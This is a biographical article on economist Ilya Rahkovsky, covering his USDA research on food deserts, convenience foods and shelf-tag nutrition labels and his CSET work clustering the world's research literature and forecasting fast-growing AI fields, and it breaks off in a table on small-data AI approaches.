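# Ilya Rahkovsky: from food economics to measuring AI research at Georgetown's CSET

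## Education, food economics and the move to data science

Ilya Rahkovsky is an economist and data scientist. Rahkovsky first studied Americans' food purchases at the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) and then, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), helped measure the world's artificial intelligence (AI) research, companies and workers.

CSET is a policy research centre within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. In its annual report, CSET (2023) said its purpose was to give decision-makers "data-driven analysis on the security implications of emerging technologies". CSET lists the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a public platform for data tools, as one of its initiatives. Rahkovsky worked on one of these tools, the Map of Science, which displays groups of closely linked research articles.

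Policy centres employ data scientists because official statistics leave out much of what policymakers want to know about AI. To count a country's AI companies or workers, researchers must first define them and then find records to search. CSET's staff biography, *Ilya Rahkovsky*, lists an April 2021 report on the U.S. AI workforce. The stated reason for the report was that poor data weakens any policy to enlarge that workforce. CSET therefore has a data team alongside its policy analysts. According to CSET, Ronnie-Jade Kinoshita, its deputy director of data science and research, is responsible for matching the team's projects to the analysts' needs.

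### Training and the USDA years

Rahkovsky earned a B.A. in mathematics from the University of Michigan-Dearborn and a Ph.D. in economics from Michigan State University. CSET's biography does not give the dates of the degrees or the title of the dissertation. According to the biography, Rahkovsky then worked as a research economist at USDA's Economic Research Service, studying consumer demand (what people buy at which prices), spatial competition (how the location of shops matters) and the economics of information (whether telling shoppers more changes what they buy).

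Food economics still accounts for most of Rahkovsky's papers. Rankless' profile *Ilya Rahkovsky*, built on the bibliographic database OpenAlex, lists 25 papers, 16 of them under obesity, physical activity and diet. These counts are approximate because they depend on software matching papers to the right author.

### Food deserts

A food desert is a neighbourhood, usually a poor one, without a supermarket nearby. In 2010, 9.7% of Americans lived in a low-income area more than a mile from a supermarket. In 2014, Congress set aside $125 million over five years to bring healthy food to such places, and many states had their own schemes. The spending makes most sense if distance from shops is a major reason poorer Americans eat worse.

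In *Food Choices and Store Proximity* (2015), Rahkovsky and Snyder looked for a link between how close people live to food stores and what they buy. They used 2010 data from the Nielsen Homescan panel, whose members record their grocery purchases and where they made them. After dropping households with missing data, unmatched addresses or implausibly small grocery bills, they had 25,747 households, of which 1,857 lived in what USDA calls a low-income, low-access (LILA) area. A census tract is low-income if its poverty rate exceeds 20% or its median family income is below 80% of the state or metropolitan median. It is low-access if at least 500 residents, or 30% of them, live more than a mile from a supermarket, or more than ten miles in rural areas.

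Earlier researchers had mostly counted the shops around a home. Rahkovsky and Snyder also knew which shops each household used, so they could calculate how far people went to buy food. Almost all low-income, low-access (LILA) households shopped more than a mile from home. Their average trip, weighted by spending, was 7.5 miles, compared with 5.6 miles for other households.

The two economists sorted purchases into 14 food groups, chosen partly for their nutritional differences, and fitted a demand model, the Exact Affine Stone Index. In simplified form, the model gives the share *w* of a household's food budget that goes to food group *j*:

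wⱼ = Σₖ aⱼₖ ln pₖ + b₁ⱼ y + b₂ⱼ y² + b₃ⱼ y³ + Σₘ gⱼₘ zₘ + uⱼ

Here the *p*'s are the prices of the food groups, *y* is the logarithm of the household's price-adjusted food spending, the *z*'s are household characteristics, and *u* captures remaining differences in taste. The squared and cubed terms let the share of, say, fruit rise with spending and then level off. One of the *z*'s is whether the household lives in a LILA area, so its coefficient compares households inside and outside these areas that face the same prices, spend the same amount on food and are similar in characteristics such as race, schooling and children. A further correction accounts for households that bought nothing from a food group in a given quarter.

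The differences were statistically significant but small. LILA households bought 4.3% less fruit, 2.4% fewer vegetables, 10.4% less low-fat milk and 8.6% more red meat than comparable households elsewhere. (The report's summary gives slightly different figures, such as 4.5% for fruit.) A college education made more difference than the neighbourhood did, with graduates buying 19% more fruit than people who had stopped at high school. Prices differed by only about 1% between the two kinds of area, so they did not explain the gap. When Rahkovsky and Snyder split the LILA definition in two, low income was more closely associated with unhealthy purchases than low access was. An extra mile of travel was associated with only 0.42% more fruit for a LILA household.

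The panel has too few poor households, the shop data miss some of the small independent stores common in poor areas, and the study leaves out meals at restaurants and schools. Rahkovsky and Snyder warned that their results may not apply to very poor households, who are among the people food-desert policy is meant to help.

Even a better sample would not show whether people eat badly because shops are far away, or shops are far away because few people nearby want to buy fresh food. A comparison of neighbourhoods at one moment fits both explanations. In *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality*, Allcott, Diamond and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the two by studying what happened when a supermarket opened or a household moved. Rahkovsky was one of the six authors. The paper, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, replaced two earlier ones, including a 2015 paper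 by Rahkovsky with Jessie Handbury and Molly Schnell.

The six economists wanted to explain why households in the top quarter by income bought healthier groceries than those in the bottom quarter, a gap of 0.56 standard deviations on a version of USDA's Healthy Eating Index. They followed Homescan households, about 61,000 a year from 2007, through a period in which 6,721 supermarkets opened across the country. Some of the economists wrote in Route Fifty's *Eliminating Food Deserts Won't Help Poorer Americans Eat Healthier* (2019) that more than 1,000 supermarkets opened in former food deserts. People used the new shops, but mostly in place of other supermarkets. Even households in ZIP codes with no supermarket already bought 85% of their groceries at supermarkets. Access to supermarkets explained at most about 1.5% of the gap in the short run. Households that moved shifted towards the eating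 habits of their new area, but so slightly that where people lived could explain no more than 2 to 3% of the gap.

The authors then built a demand model to simulate a larger change, giving the poorest quarter of households the same products and prices as the richest quarter. In the simulation, the gap shrank by about 10%. Differences in demand accounted for the other 90%.

Any such estimate must account for the effect of tastes on prices, because a shop can charge more for apples where people love them. Allcott and colleagues addressed this problem by using differences between supermarket chains. If one chain can supply pizza cheaply and another apples, then pizza will be cheap in cities where the first chain dominates, whatever the locals like. The method fails if chains cluster where tastes already suit them. The researchers could not rule that out directly, but their results changed little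 when they added controls for geography and income.

In the paper's breakdown, education accounts for about a fifth of the differences in preference between income groups, and knowledge of nutrition for another 14%, so "demand" should not be read as a fixed trait of poor households. The panel also follows movers for only a few years, which is too short to show the effect of growing up somewhere else. Still, the evidence is much stronger than a comparison of neighbourhoods, and it is consistent with the 2015 report. The six authors are listed alphabetically, so the byline doesn't show how much of the work is Rahkovsky's.

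### Convenience foods and nutrition labels

Rahkovsky is listed first, out of alphabetical order, on a later USDA report, *Consumers Balance Time and Money in Purchasing Convenience Foods* (Rahkovsky, Jo and Carlson, 2018). The report uses data on 4,826 households from a nationally representative USDA survey of 2012–13 and divides their food into four classes by how much effort it saves: fast food, full-service restaurant meals, ready-to-eat food from shops, and shop food that needs real preparation. Restaurants counted as fast food if customers pay before they eat, and food that takes a sharp knife to prepare did not count as ready to eat.

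The study used a model from the same family as the 2015 report's to separate the effects of factors that often occur together, such as having a job and having money. Households in which every adult worked bought 72% more from full-service restaurants than other households, and 12% less ready-to-eat food from shops. Households with children bought 19% more fast food and 38% less from full-service restaurants. The proximity and number of restaurants had no consistent effect, which fits the food-desert findings.

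Some of the estimates are hard to take literally. Participation in SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, is associated with a 102% decrease in full-service restaurant purchases, but purchases cannot fall by more than 100%. The model estimates effects around an average household, so the most likely interpretation is that the estimate has the right direction but the wrong size.

The research on labels began with Guiding Stars, a system introduced in September 2006 by Hannaford, a supermarket chain in the northeastern United States. The system puts up to three stars on the shelf tags of more nutritious products. An algorithm adds points for things like fibre and whole grains and subtracts them for things like sodium and added sugar.

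In an earlier study, *Point-of-Sale Nutrition Information and the Demand for Ready-to-Eat Cereals*, Lin, Gao and Lee (2011) found no discernible impact on cereal sales between April 2008 and April 2010. But they had no sales figures from before the launch, so they would have missed any quick shift in buying habits. They proposed using earlier data and a different method of comparison.

Two of the three did so with Rahkovsky as first author. *Effects of the Guiding Stars Program on purchases of ready-to-eat cereals* (Rahkovsky, Lin and colleagues, 2013) used scanner data from a year before the launch to April 2008 to compare 134 Hannaford stores with 134 similar stores elsewhere. During the first 20 months, sales of cereals without stars fell by 13% at Hannaford and by 10% at the comparison stores, according to *Study: Gold star nutrition ratings appear to work*, an Associated Press report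 (Sharp, 2013). Looking at Hannaford alone would therefore have overstated the stars' apparent effect several times over.

In the full analysis, which also controlled for prices, marketing and demographics, unstarred cereals lost an estimated 2.58 percentage points of market share (reported in Lin, Guthrie and colleagues, 2014, *Simulating the Potential Effects of a Shelf-Tag Nutrition Information Program and Pricing*). Cereals with one star gained 1.15 points, two-star cereals 0.89 and three-star cereals 0.54. This is decent evidence that the tags influenced some shoppers, but it is weaker than evidence from an experiment, because Hannaford chose to adopt the system and its customers may have differed from those of the comparison stores in ways that the matching missed.

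In the 2014 paper, Rahkovsky and four co-authors applied the estimates to a national survey of what Americans eat to simulate putting star tags in every shop. In the simulation, the tags had small effects on whole grains, sugar, sodium and calories, and a 10% change in prices had somewhat larger ones. A food with a better overall score can still be worse on a particular nutrient. One-star cereals, for example, had 651 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams, compared with 564 for unstarred ones.

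### The move to CSET and later work

The May 2019 version of the food-deserts paper still lists a USDA address for Rahkovsky. The earliest publication in Rahkovsky's CSET biography is a July 2020 data brief on identifying AI-related companies, so Rahkovsky probably changed employers between those dates. The latest is the Country Activity Tracker of August 2022, a tool for comparing countries' AI research, patents and investment. CSET now lists Rahkovsky as an alumnus. Rahkovsky also taught statistics and machine learning at Johns Hopkins University, but the biography doesn't give the years.

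The evidence for Rahkovsky's next job is thinner. The Org, a site of company organisation charts, has a profile, *Ilya Rahkovsky*, that lists Rahkovsky as a senior data scientist at Related Sciences, reporting to its head of data science, Eric Czech. Related Sciences (2023) calls itself a "data science-driven drug discovery firm". The profile is undated and is not the company's own, so the job is plausible but unconfirmed, as is a lectureship at American University that the profile also lists. The profile's only explanation for the change of field is an unsourced line about a lasting interest in data and a decision to go into data science after college. It leaves out Rahkovsky's doctorate in economics and years at USDA.

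Judging by the methods, Rahkovsky's experience with imperfect data probably carried over from food research to AI. He and Snyder had to link records on shoppers, shops and census tracts that different organisations kept for different purposes. When they could not link a purchase to a particular shop, they sometimes assigned it to the nearest one of the same name. Homescan had stopped recording the weight of loose produce, so they estimated 2010 prices for that produce from 2005 and 2006 data. Counting AI companies or adding up investment deals involves similar problems, because records do not match, amounts are missing, and someone has to decide what counts as AI.

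Rahkovsky's food research fits only partly with his work at CSET. The food studies rest on economic theory about how households divide a budget, and the best of them are designed to isolate a cause. Most of his listed CSET work involves finding, classifying and counting things. CSET used machine learning for some of that classifying, but the food studies described here show no sign of it. Outside CSET, the only sign of machine learning in his biography is his teaching at Johns Hopkins.

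## Grouping the world's research papers into clusters

At CSET, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) sorted 104.9 million articles from the world's scientific literature into 126,915 research clusters, groups of articles that cite each other unusually often. Their paper, *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, used the clusters to study which kinds of AI research six large funders were supporting. The clusters cover every science, not only AI, and CSET later used much the same method to build the Map of Science.

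A keyword search for AI research finds only the papers that use the words the searcher thought of, and a new line of work may not have a settled name yet. Citations can avoid this problem because researchers mostly cite work on problems close to their own. The five authors took the idea from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who suggested identifying research communities by how their members' claims build on one another.

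### Merging four databases

The team began with 382.8 million records from Web of Science, Dimensions, Microsoft Academic Graph and the Chinese National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large Chinese-language collection. These four databases overlap and have no common numbering system, so the same article could appear several times.

To find duplicates, the team first stripped accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from the text so that small differences in typing would not matter. They then compared six features of each record: title, abstract, year, authors' surnames, references and DOI (a permanent code for a publication). Two records that shared at least three of these counted as one article, though references counted only when both records came from the same database. The team then looked for near-duplicates among records from the same year by comparing their titles and abstracts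 with simhash, an algorithm that gives similar texts similar numerical fingerprints. This left 237.6 million documents.

Fewer than half of these, 108.9 million, were articles with at least one known citation link, meaning that they cited another article or were cited by one. The 54.7 million articles with links in both directions formed the core, which alone determined the initial clusters.

English titles make up 67% of the unique documents but 94% of the core. Part of the reason is that CNKI came without citation links, so the team had to match references in the full texts to article titles. It matched about half of CNKI's non-Chinese references, compared with a rate of about 75% for Web of Science. The final clusters contain 11.4 million articles with Chinese titles. At most 4 million of these were in the core, and the rest joined clusters that had formed without them.

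The number of documents with Japanese titles fell from 12.1 million to about 500,000. This loss probably matters less than it seems, because most of the missing documents have no references, citations or author affiliations and so may not be research articles. Of the 4.5 million documents with a known Japanese affiliation, 3.7 million remained.

### From citations to clusters

The core articles had 1.4 billion citation links between them. The team divided this network with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for a grouping with high modularity, the share of links that fall inside clusters minus the share expected by chance. A score near 0 means the grouping is no better than random, and a score near 1 means almost all citations stay inside a cluster. In outline, the algorithm starts with every article on its own and moves articles between groups when a move improves the score. It then treats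 each group as a single point and repeats the process.

The algorithm has a setting, called the resolution, that controls how fine the grouping is. The team tried 20 starting values to find one that gave clusters of several hundred articles on average. The team chose this size based on earlier work by two of its members, Richard Klavans and Kevin Boyack, and a different size would have produced a different map.

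The result was 224,000 preliminary clusters, ranging in size from two articles to more than 20,000. The paper gives their average size as 468, but 54.7 million articles in 224,000 clusters works out at about 244. The published figure probably comes from dividing the 104.9 million articles in the final corpus by the number of preliminary clusters.

The team then deleted every cluster with fewer than 50 articles, because these were noisy and changed from run to run. That removed about 97,000 clusters, or 43% of the total. The team next tried to place the articles from those clusters, the articles outside the core, and those indexed since June 2020 by assigning each to the surviving cluster it had the most links to. This placed 41 million articles and left 13 million unassigned. Many of these had links to newly assigned articles, so repeating the step placed another 9 million. The team left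 out the last 4 million because their links were too weak. The 126,915 final clusters contain an average of about 830 articles.

To draw a map, the team also needed to know how close the clusters were to each other. They defined the strength of the connection from cluster A to cluster B as:

strength from A to B = links between A and B ÷ all links between A and other clusters

Suppose cluster A has 1,000 links to other clusters and 150 of them go to cluster B. The strength from A to B is then 150/1,000, or 0.15. If B has 3,000 links to other clusters, the same 150 links give a strength from B to A of 0.05. The measure deliberately differs by direction because a small specialty can depend heavily on a large field that has many other neighbours. The team kept each cluster's 20 strongest connections and used a layout program to place well-connected clusters near each other. Distances on the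 map are approximate because a flat picture can't exactly reproduce the connections among more than 100,000 clusters.

### Do the clusters mean anything?

The Leiden algorithm involves chance, so two runs on the same data can give different clusters. Rahkovsky and colleagues tested how much this mattered using three sets of articles, from 2005–2014, 2005–2015 and 2005–2016. They ran the algorithm from ten random starting points and calculated two scores for each result.

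One score was modularity, which averaged 0.183. On the usual definition, this means roughly 18% of citations stayed within a cluster, because chance would put almost no citations inside clusters this small and numerous. The other score used review articles, which survey a topic and so give an independent idea of which papers belong together. The team counted any article with 100 to 1,000 references as a review. On average, 24.3% of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review.

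That is far better than chance, but three-quarters of the literature a reviewer thought relevant was still outside the cluster. A much higher score may not be realistic, because reviews often cover more ground than a cluster of a few hundred articles, and some articles with 100 references are not reviews. The paper does not compare the result with another clustering of the same corpus, which would have made the number easier to judge.

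Both scores hardly changed between runs, with standard deviations of 0.0018 and 0.0025, and the authors concluded that the clusters were very stable. The scores are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because two runs can group articles differently and still get the same overall score. The authors reported elsewhere in the paper that the make-up of the AI clusters did change between runs.

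The clusters might not correspond to topics, even if the algorithm produced the same ones every time. Articles may cite each other because their authors share a language or a professional network, and the algorithm would group those articles just as reliably. One cluster that CSET analysts later examined contained some work on explaining AI systems, along with papers on negotiation, English classes and after-action reviews. Rahkovsky and colleagues also warned that a subject a person would see as one field, such as self-driving cars, can be split across several clusters.

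### Who did what

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Rahkovsky "implemented the methods and co-wrote the paper". Autumn Toney analysed the results, made the figures and tables, and co-wrote the text. Boyack and Klavans played "a fundamental role in developing and testing the methods". They worked for SciTech Strategies, a company that CSET paid to help with the project. Dewey Murdick of CSET oversaw the work and wrote the abstract and discussion.

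According to ETO's *Documentation* for the public Map of Science, Murdick conceived and started the project, and SciTech Strategies developed many of the algorithms and metrics. Rahkovsky built an initial cluster dataset and an interface in Tableau, a program for making interactive charts, and these informed the design of the first version. Jennifer Melot, Neha Singh and Brian Love developed the original public interface. ETO's *Documentation* for the cluster dataset also credits Rahkovsky with working on the clustering methodology, combining article data into facts about clusters and developing the main metrics.

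CSET calls its combined collection of articles the Merged Academic Corpus. ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus credits Rahkovsky, Melot and Katherine Quinn with linking records of the same article, and credits the three of them and others with merging the information attached to those records. So Rahkovsky built much of the early system, but Murdick had the idea for the Map, and a good part of the method came from SciTech Strategies.

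### The Map since 2021

In August 2021, CSET added data, adopted a more stable clustering method and replaced the paper's clusters with newly numbered ones. The public could first explore the clusters that October, when CSET released a prototype of the Map. In the announcement, which Price (2021) reproduced in *New Interactive Resource*, CSET counted more than 260 million documents and about 100,000 clusters. ETO released its own version of the Map in October 2022.

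In December 2023, ETO announced that it could no longer include data from CNKI. Many Chinese-language articles disappeared from the Map as a result, and ETO still advises against using the Map to draw firm conclusions about Chinese research. This is a serious gap for CSET, whose analysts often compare China with the United States.

The biggest change came in December 2025, with a new method, developed by Quinn, that groups articles by the wording of their titles and abstracts as well as by citations. Some of the old clusters mixed "wildly different themes or subjects" because one article happened to cite another, as the team explained in ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science*. In the new method, a language model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts. CSET uses these lists to link similar articles, then combines that network with the citation network.

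| | 2021 paper | Map of Science in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Dimensions, Microsoft Academic Graph, Web of Science, CNKI | The Lens, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, arXiv, Papers with Code |
| Unique records | 237.6 million | more than 280 million |
| Links between articles | citations | citations and similar text |
| Clustering algorithm | Leiden | Leiden |
| Smallest cluster at formation | 50 articles | 50 articles |
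| Number of clusters | 126,915 | about 91,000 |

ETO no longer uses any of the four original databases, and none of the original clusters remain. The basic procedure is the same. ETO still merges its source databases, runs the Leiden algorithm, deletes clusters with fewer than 50 articles and moves their articles to the best-connected neighbouring cluster. It also still counts any article with 100 to 1,000 references as a review and uses a layout program from the same family. The rule for duplicates compares the same six features but is now looser, because a match on title and year is enough.

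CSET has also addressed the weakness in the old stability test by directly measuring whether the same articles stay together. It runs the algorithm five times and ignores any citation link whose two articles land in the same cluster fewer than three times. After this, fewer than 1% of articles change clusters between runs, although some of the improvement comes from removing the links that caused instability.

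CSET uses only articles more than 1,000 days old to form the clusters, which it last redrew in 2025. It adds each newer article to the cluster with which that article has the strongest links. Articles in a field that began to grow rapidly in 2023 or later, as much work on large language models did, may therefore be scattered among older subjects until CSET clusters the literature again.

Commercial licences prevented Rahkovsky and colleagues from sharing most of their data, but outsiders can now check more of this work. In July 2026, CSET published a dataset of the current clusters, including their leading papers, authors and organisations, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the release, though the full corpus is still private.

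### Finding AI safety research

AI safety research, which aims to prevent unintended behaviour by AI systems, is a good test of the Map because it has no agreed boundaries. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for three kinds of this research: robustness (making systems work in unusual or hostile conditions), interpretability (understanding how systems work internally) and reward learning (having a system learn what people want instead of giving it a fixed goal).

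Toner and Acharya started with keywords such as "adversarial example" and "inverse reinforcement learning". In 42 clusters, at least 5% of the papers contained one of the keywords and at least half were about AI. They cut the list to 13 by reading titles, then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each cluster and kept those in which at least 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers. The main advantage of clusters over a plain search is that they can find relevant papers that contain none of the keywords.

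One cluster of 4,406 papers was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. The United States published the most in all three areas. China's output grew quickly in robustness, while the European Union came a close second in interpretability, perhaps because its 2016 privacy law raised the prospect of a legal right to an explanation. Toner and Acharya compared their 15,197 papers with the 1.9 million in all clusters where most papers were about AI, and suggested that safety might be less than 1% of AI research.

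The figure is approximate because the eight clusters include some irrelevant papers and other clusters include relevant ones. The sorting also took judgement. For one reward-learning cluster, the share of relevant papers is given as 81% in the main text and 56% in the appendix, though either is enough for inclusion. Toner and Acharya thanked Rahkovsky and Toney for "valuable data support" and cited the 2021 paper for the clustering method. This supporting role is Rahkovsky's most direct connection to AI safety research in these sources. The August 2021 update had replaced all eight clusters before the report came out, so Toner and Acharya listed the closest match for each in the new Map.

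Since December 2023, users of the Map have been able to filter directly for AI safety. The filter relies on a classifier, a program that labels each article as relevant to AI safety or not. The Map's subject search now returns clusters in which at least 10% of the articles from the past five years have the AI safety label. ETO credits James Dunham and Christian Schoeberl with developing the corpus's article classifiers and does not mention Rahkovsky in that role.

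To train the classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. ETO chose a broad definition that includes robustness, explainability, unwanted bias and alignment with human values, but excludes most policy research. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the articles and agreed with the first reader 75% of the time. The developers then wrote 83 simple rules, mostly based on keywords, and used them to provisionally label a larger set that included 15,000 unread articles. They trained the final model on those labels.

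In tests against human labels, 73.1% of the articles that the model marked as AI safety were correctly marked (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the actual AI safety articles (its recall). At those rates, it would mark about 109 articles for every 100 real ones. Its totals can be about right because wrongly marked articles largely offset missed ones, even though more than a quarter of the articles it marks are not about AI safety. Precision is probably lower in everyday use, because the developers picked many of the test articles from places where safety research was likely to appear, and it is much rarer in AI research as a whole.

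ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used this classifier to count about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research. This share is higher than the figure of less than 1% in Toner and Acharya's report because ETO used a wider definition and counted articles in any cluster.

Comparisons over time are less reliable. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, puts the American share at 40%. The share was 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, in the count for 2018 to 2023, and 21%, or 11,829 articles, in ETO's latest figures, for 2019 to 2024. American output was growing, so a real decline cannot explain the drop in the number of articles. A more likely cause is that ETO changed the corpus's data sources and its method of identifying authors' organisations in October 2025.

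## Forecasting which research areas will grow

Funding agencies want to know which research areas will matter in a few years, as well as where scientists are working now. In the 2021 paper, Rahkovsky and colleagues therefore forecast which of their clusters would have extreme growth, meaning a cluster's share of the world's articles would rise by at least 8% a year for three years, or about 26% in all. They then looked at how often six large funders supported the AI clusters they had forecast to grow this fast.

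The method comes from *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (2020) by Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper. They borrowed the threshold from business, where analysts have long treated 10% annual revenue growth as the mark of a promising market. World scientific output grows by about 2% a year, so an 8% rise in share means roughly 10% more articles.

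Klavans and colleagues measured growth from a cluster's earlier peak, so that a recovery from a slump would not count. In one of their examples, a cluster's share grew 14.8% annually after the forecast but only 6.3% annually from its peak two years earlier, so it did not qualify.

### Four predictors and a ranking

The model uses four facts about each cluster:

- Paper vitality measures how recent the cluster's articles are. Each article counts as 1/(age + 1), so one from this year counts as 1 and one from last year as 1/2. Paper vitality is the average.
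- Top-250 sources is the logarithm of the number of articles in 250 leading journals and conferences.
- Growth stage is 1/(1 + years since the cluster's share of world output peaked). A cluster at its peak now scores 1.
- Citation vitality measures how recent the articles citing the cluster are, with the same discount for age.

These measures have different units, so the team standardised each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above average. The formula is:

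score = 0.473 × paper vitality + 0.113 × top-250 sources + 0.292 × growth stage + 0.1 × citation vitality

Suppose a cluster has standardised values of 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, in that order. Its score is 0.710 + 0.057 + 0.292 + 0.1, or about 1.16. The paper calls this an "extreme growth probability", but a probability can't be more than 1. The coefficients come from a probit regression, which estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Getting a probability would require adding a constant and converting the total using the normal curve. The formula leaves out both steps, which doesn't matter if the score is used only to rank clusters.

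Rahkovsky and colleagues used the model to rank the 55,975 clusters with at least 20 articles in the previous 12 months, and forecast extreme growth for the top 2,000, or 3.6%. Because they chose how many clusters to select, the forecasts can't indicate whether an unusually large or small number of fields is about to grow rapidly.

In a later post, CSET forecast extreme growth for 4,187 clusters, although 50,076 had grown by at least 8% a year over the previous three years. The larger figure probably includes very small clusters, which would help explain the gap. A cluster that goes from five articles a year to seven in three years has grown by about 12% a year.

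Klavans and colleagues had chosen the predictors from ten candidates, using data from Scopus, Elsevier's database of research articles. They started with the best single predictor and added others until the improvement became small. A cluster's size added almost nothing, but its growth stage mattered a great deal. Among clusters with at least 20 articles in 2013, 17.9% of those at their peak went on to extreme growth, compared with 1.6% of those two years past their peak. Part of this difference follows from the definition of extreme growth, because a cluster past its peak has to return to that level before any growth counts.

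The 2021 paper seems to apply one coefficient to the wrong variable. The 2020 paper gives a weight of 0.1 to the *change* in reference vitality, which shows whether a cluster's articles cite newer work than they used to. The 2021 paper gives that weight to how recently other articles cited the cluster, without explaining the switch. The effect on the ranking is probably modest because this is the smallest of the four weights.

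### How good were the forecasts?

Klavans and colleagues judged their forecasts with the critical success index, a measure from weather forecasting:

critical success index = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses)

The index does not count correct forecasts that nothing will happen, which are easy to make when the event is rare. They say a good three-day storm forecast is right about one time in three and catches about half of all storms, for an index of 0.25. They took that score as their target, following an earlier U.S. intelligence research programme on emerging technology.

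Their method reached the target in six of nine broad fields. It did especially well in computing, where eight of the ten top-ranked clusters for 2014 went on to show extreme growth. Software-defined networks, for example, grew by 45.9% a year. But they set the number of forecasts at 1.5 times the number of clusters that grew, which nobody making a real forecast could know in advance.

Rahkovsky and colleagues ran their own backcasts, making forecasts from old data and comparing them with what happened. They used nine randomly seeded maps for each of three periods, 2014–2017, 2015–2018 and 2016–2019. The index averaged 0.17 for all clusters and stayed between 0.16 and 0.19. They attributed the lower scores to their merged data, which had sparser citation links than Scopus and therefore produced less distinct clusters. For AI clusters, the index averaged 0.19 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.43, mainly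 because the set of AI clusters changed from map to map.

The paper does not give the share of forecasts that were right, but a rough estimate is possible by assuming that the model picked as many clusters as grew. False alarms then equal misses, and the share correct is 2 × index ÷ (1 + index). For an index of 0.17, that is about 29%. If 3.6% of clusters grew, the model was right about eight times as often as random picks would have been.

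The same calculation gives a weaker result for AI. If about as many AI clusters grew as the model forecast, an index of 0.19 means about 32% of its AI forecasts were correct. The model forecast extreme growth for 26.8% of AI clusters, so random picks among them would have done nearly as well. But this result depends on the assumption. If the model picked 1.5 times as many clusters as grew, as in the 2020 tests, about 27% of its AI forecasts were right, against 18% by chance.

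Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. In a test on biomedical literature, 120 random picks from all topics would have found 1.8 fast-growing ones on average, while random picks from the shortlist made by Gracia's own detection program would have found 26.7. Most of such a program's apparent skill could therefore come from its shortlist. Gracia has a financial interest in the program, but this result weakens the case for it as much as for its rivals.

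The forecast made in 2020 ran to May 2023, and nobody seems to have published a score for its 2,000 clusters. Scoring them now would be difficult because CSET has since replaced the clusters. Klavans and colleagues also published forecasts for ten AI topics in their 2020 paper, including generative adversarial networks and few-shot learning. They used data through 2018 and said they looked forward to scoring the forecasts once they had data through 2021. Gracia looked for that score and found none.

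ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* comes closest to evaluating the 2021 model's forecasts. It puts their precision at about 10%, meaning that about nine in ten of the clusters the model flagged did not have extreme growth. This is much worse than the backcasts suggested. It may be close to chance, because almost 9% of the clusters in ETO's newer training data had extreme growth. However, ETO does not say which years or clusters the 10% figure covers, so the two numbers may not be comparable. The formula may not be the only reason for the low precision, because the pandemic disrupted publishing in these years and CSET changed both its sources and its clusters.

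### What six funders supported

The funder comparison uses 600 clusters in which more than half of the articles were about AI. The model forecast extreme growth for 161 of them, which contained a third of the articles. Almost half of the 161 were about computer vision.

Rahkovsky and colleagues counted a funder as a contributor to a cluster if the share of the cluster's articles that thanked the funder was above that funder's median across clusters. They could not rely on article counts per funder because 86.9 million of the 104.9 million articles in their clusters named no funder, and reporting habits differ between countries. Under their definition, each funder contributes to about half of the clusters, and they looked at how many of those the model expected to grow.

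| Funder | Articles in AI clusters that name it | Share of its clusters with forecast extreme growth |
|---|---|---|
| European Research Council | 7,037 | 36.2% |
| U.S. National Science Foundation | 22,984 | 35.0% |
| National Natural Science Foundation of China | 256,526 | 30.7% |
| U.S. National Institutes of Health | 18,821 | 30.0% |
| Japan Society for the Promotion of Science | 16,139 | 26.7% |
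| European Commission | 18,731 | 21.9% |

If a funder spread its support at random, 26.8% of the clusters it backed would have forecast extreme growth, or about 80 out of 300. If each funder contributed to exactly 300 clusters, the European Research Council backed about 109 such clusters and the European Commission about 66. The authors concluded that most of the funders did only slightly better than chance, although all of them say they support high-risk research.

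The figures cover clusters that scored well in 2020, whether or not they later grew. Publication in leading journals raises a cluster's score, so a funder whose basic research tends to appear in them will look good even if the field doesn't expand. The figures also can't show whether a funder started a trend or joined it, a question the authors left for later work.

Gracia has since compared eight funders by actual growth, using the biomedical topics that appeared in the most grants. The European Commission tied for first, with 35.8% of its topics growing fast, compared with 22.3% expected by chance. The figure for the National Science Foundation was 25.8%. This is nearly the reverse of the 2021 ranking. The studies cover different subjects, and Gracia's margins of error are around ten points, so neither ranking is strong evidence of how well a funder picks fast-growing topics in general.

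In the 2021 paper, five of the six funders supported the cluster on bias and fairness in AI above their median, and China's foundation was the exception. Authors in China wrote 1% of the cluster's articles, compared with about 37% of the articles in all 161 fast-growth clusters, going by the paper's counts. Authors in the United States wrote 48% of the cluster's articles. The foundation mostly supports researchers in China, so it may have been the exception because few of them published in this cluster. Chinese researchers may also have written about fairness in papers that cite a different literature, which would put those papers in other clusters.

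Acknowledgments also don't show how much money a project received, and authors may forget a funder or misspell its name. The team searched for variant names but didn't try to guess missing funders. ETO removed funder information from the Map in December 2025, so users can no longer make this kind of comparison there.

### AI with less data

Rahkovsky also helped apply the forecasts to a policy question. In 2021, many commentators held that AI progress depended on huge datasets, and that China therefore had an advantage because of its large population and weak privacy protections. Chahal, Toner and Rahkovsky (2021), in *Small Data’s Big AI Potential*, argued that this was less true than people assumed, because several kinds of AI can work without large sets of labelled, real-world data. They described five:

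| Approach | How it reduces the need for collected data | Clusters | Articles, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | Learns a task with plentiful data, then applies that knowledge to a related task with little | 9 | 8,102 |
| Data labelling | Labels data automatically, or picks out the examples most worth labelling | 16 | 11,405 |
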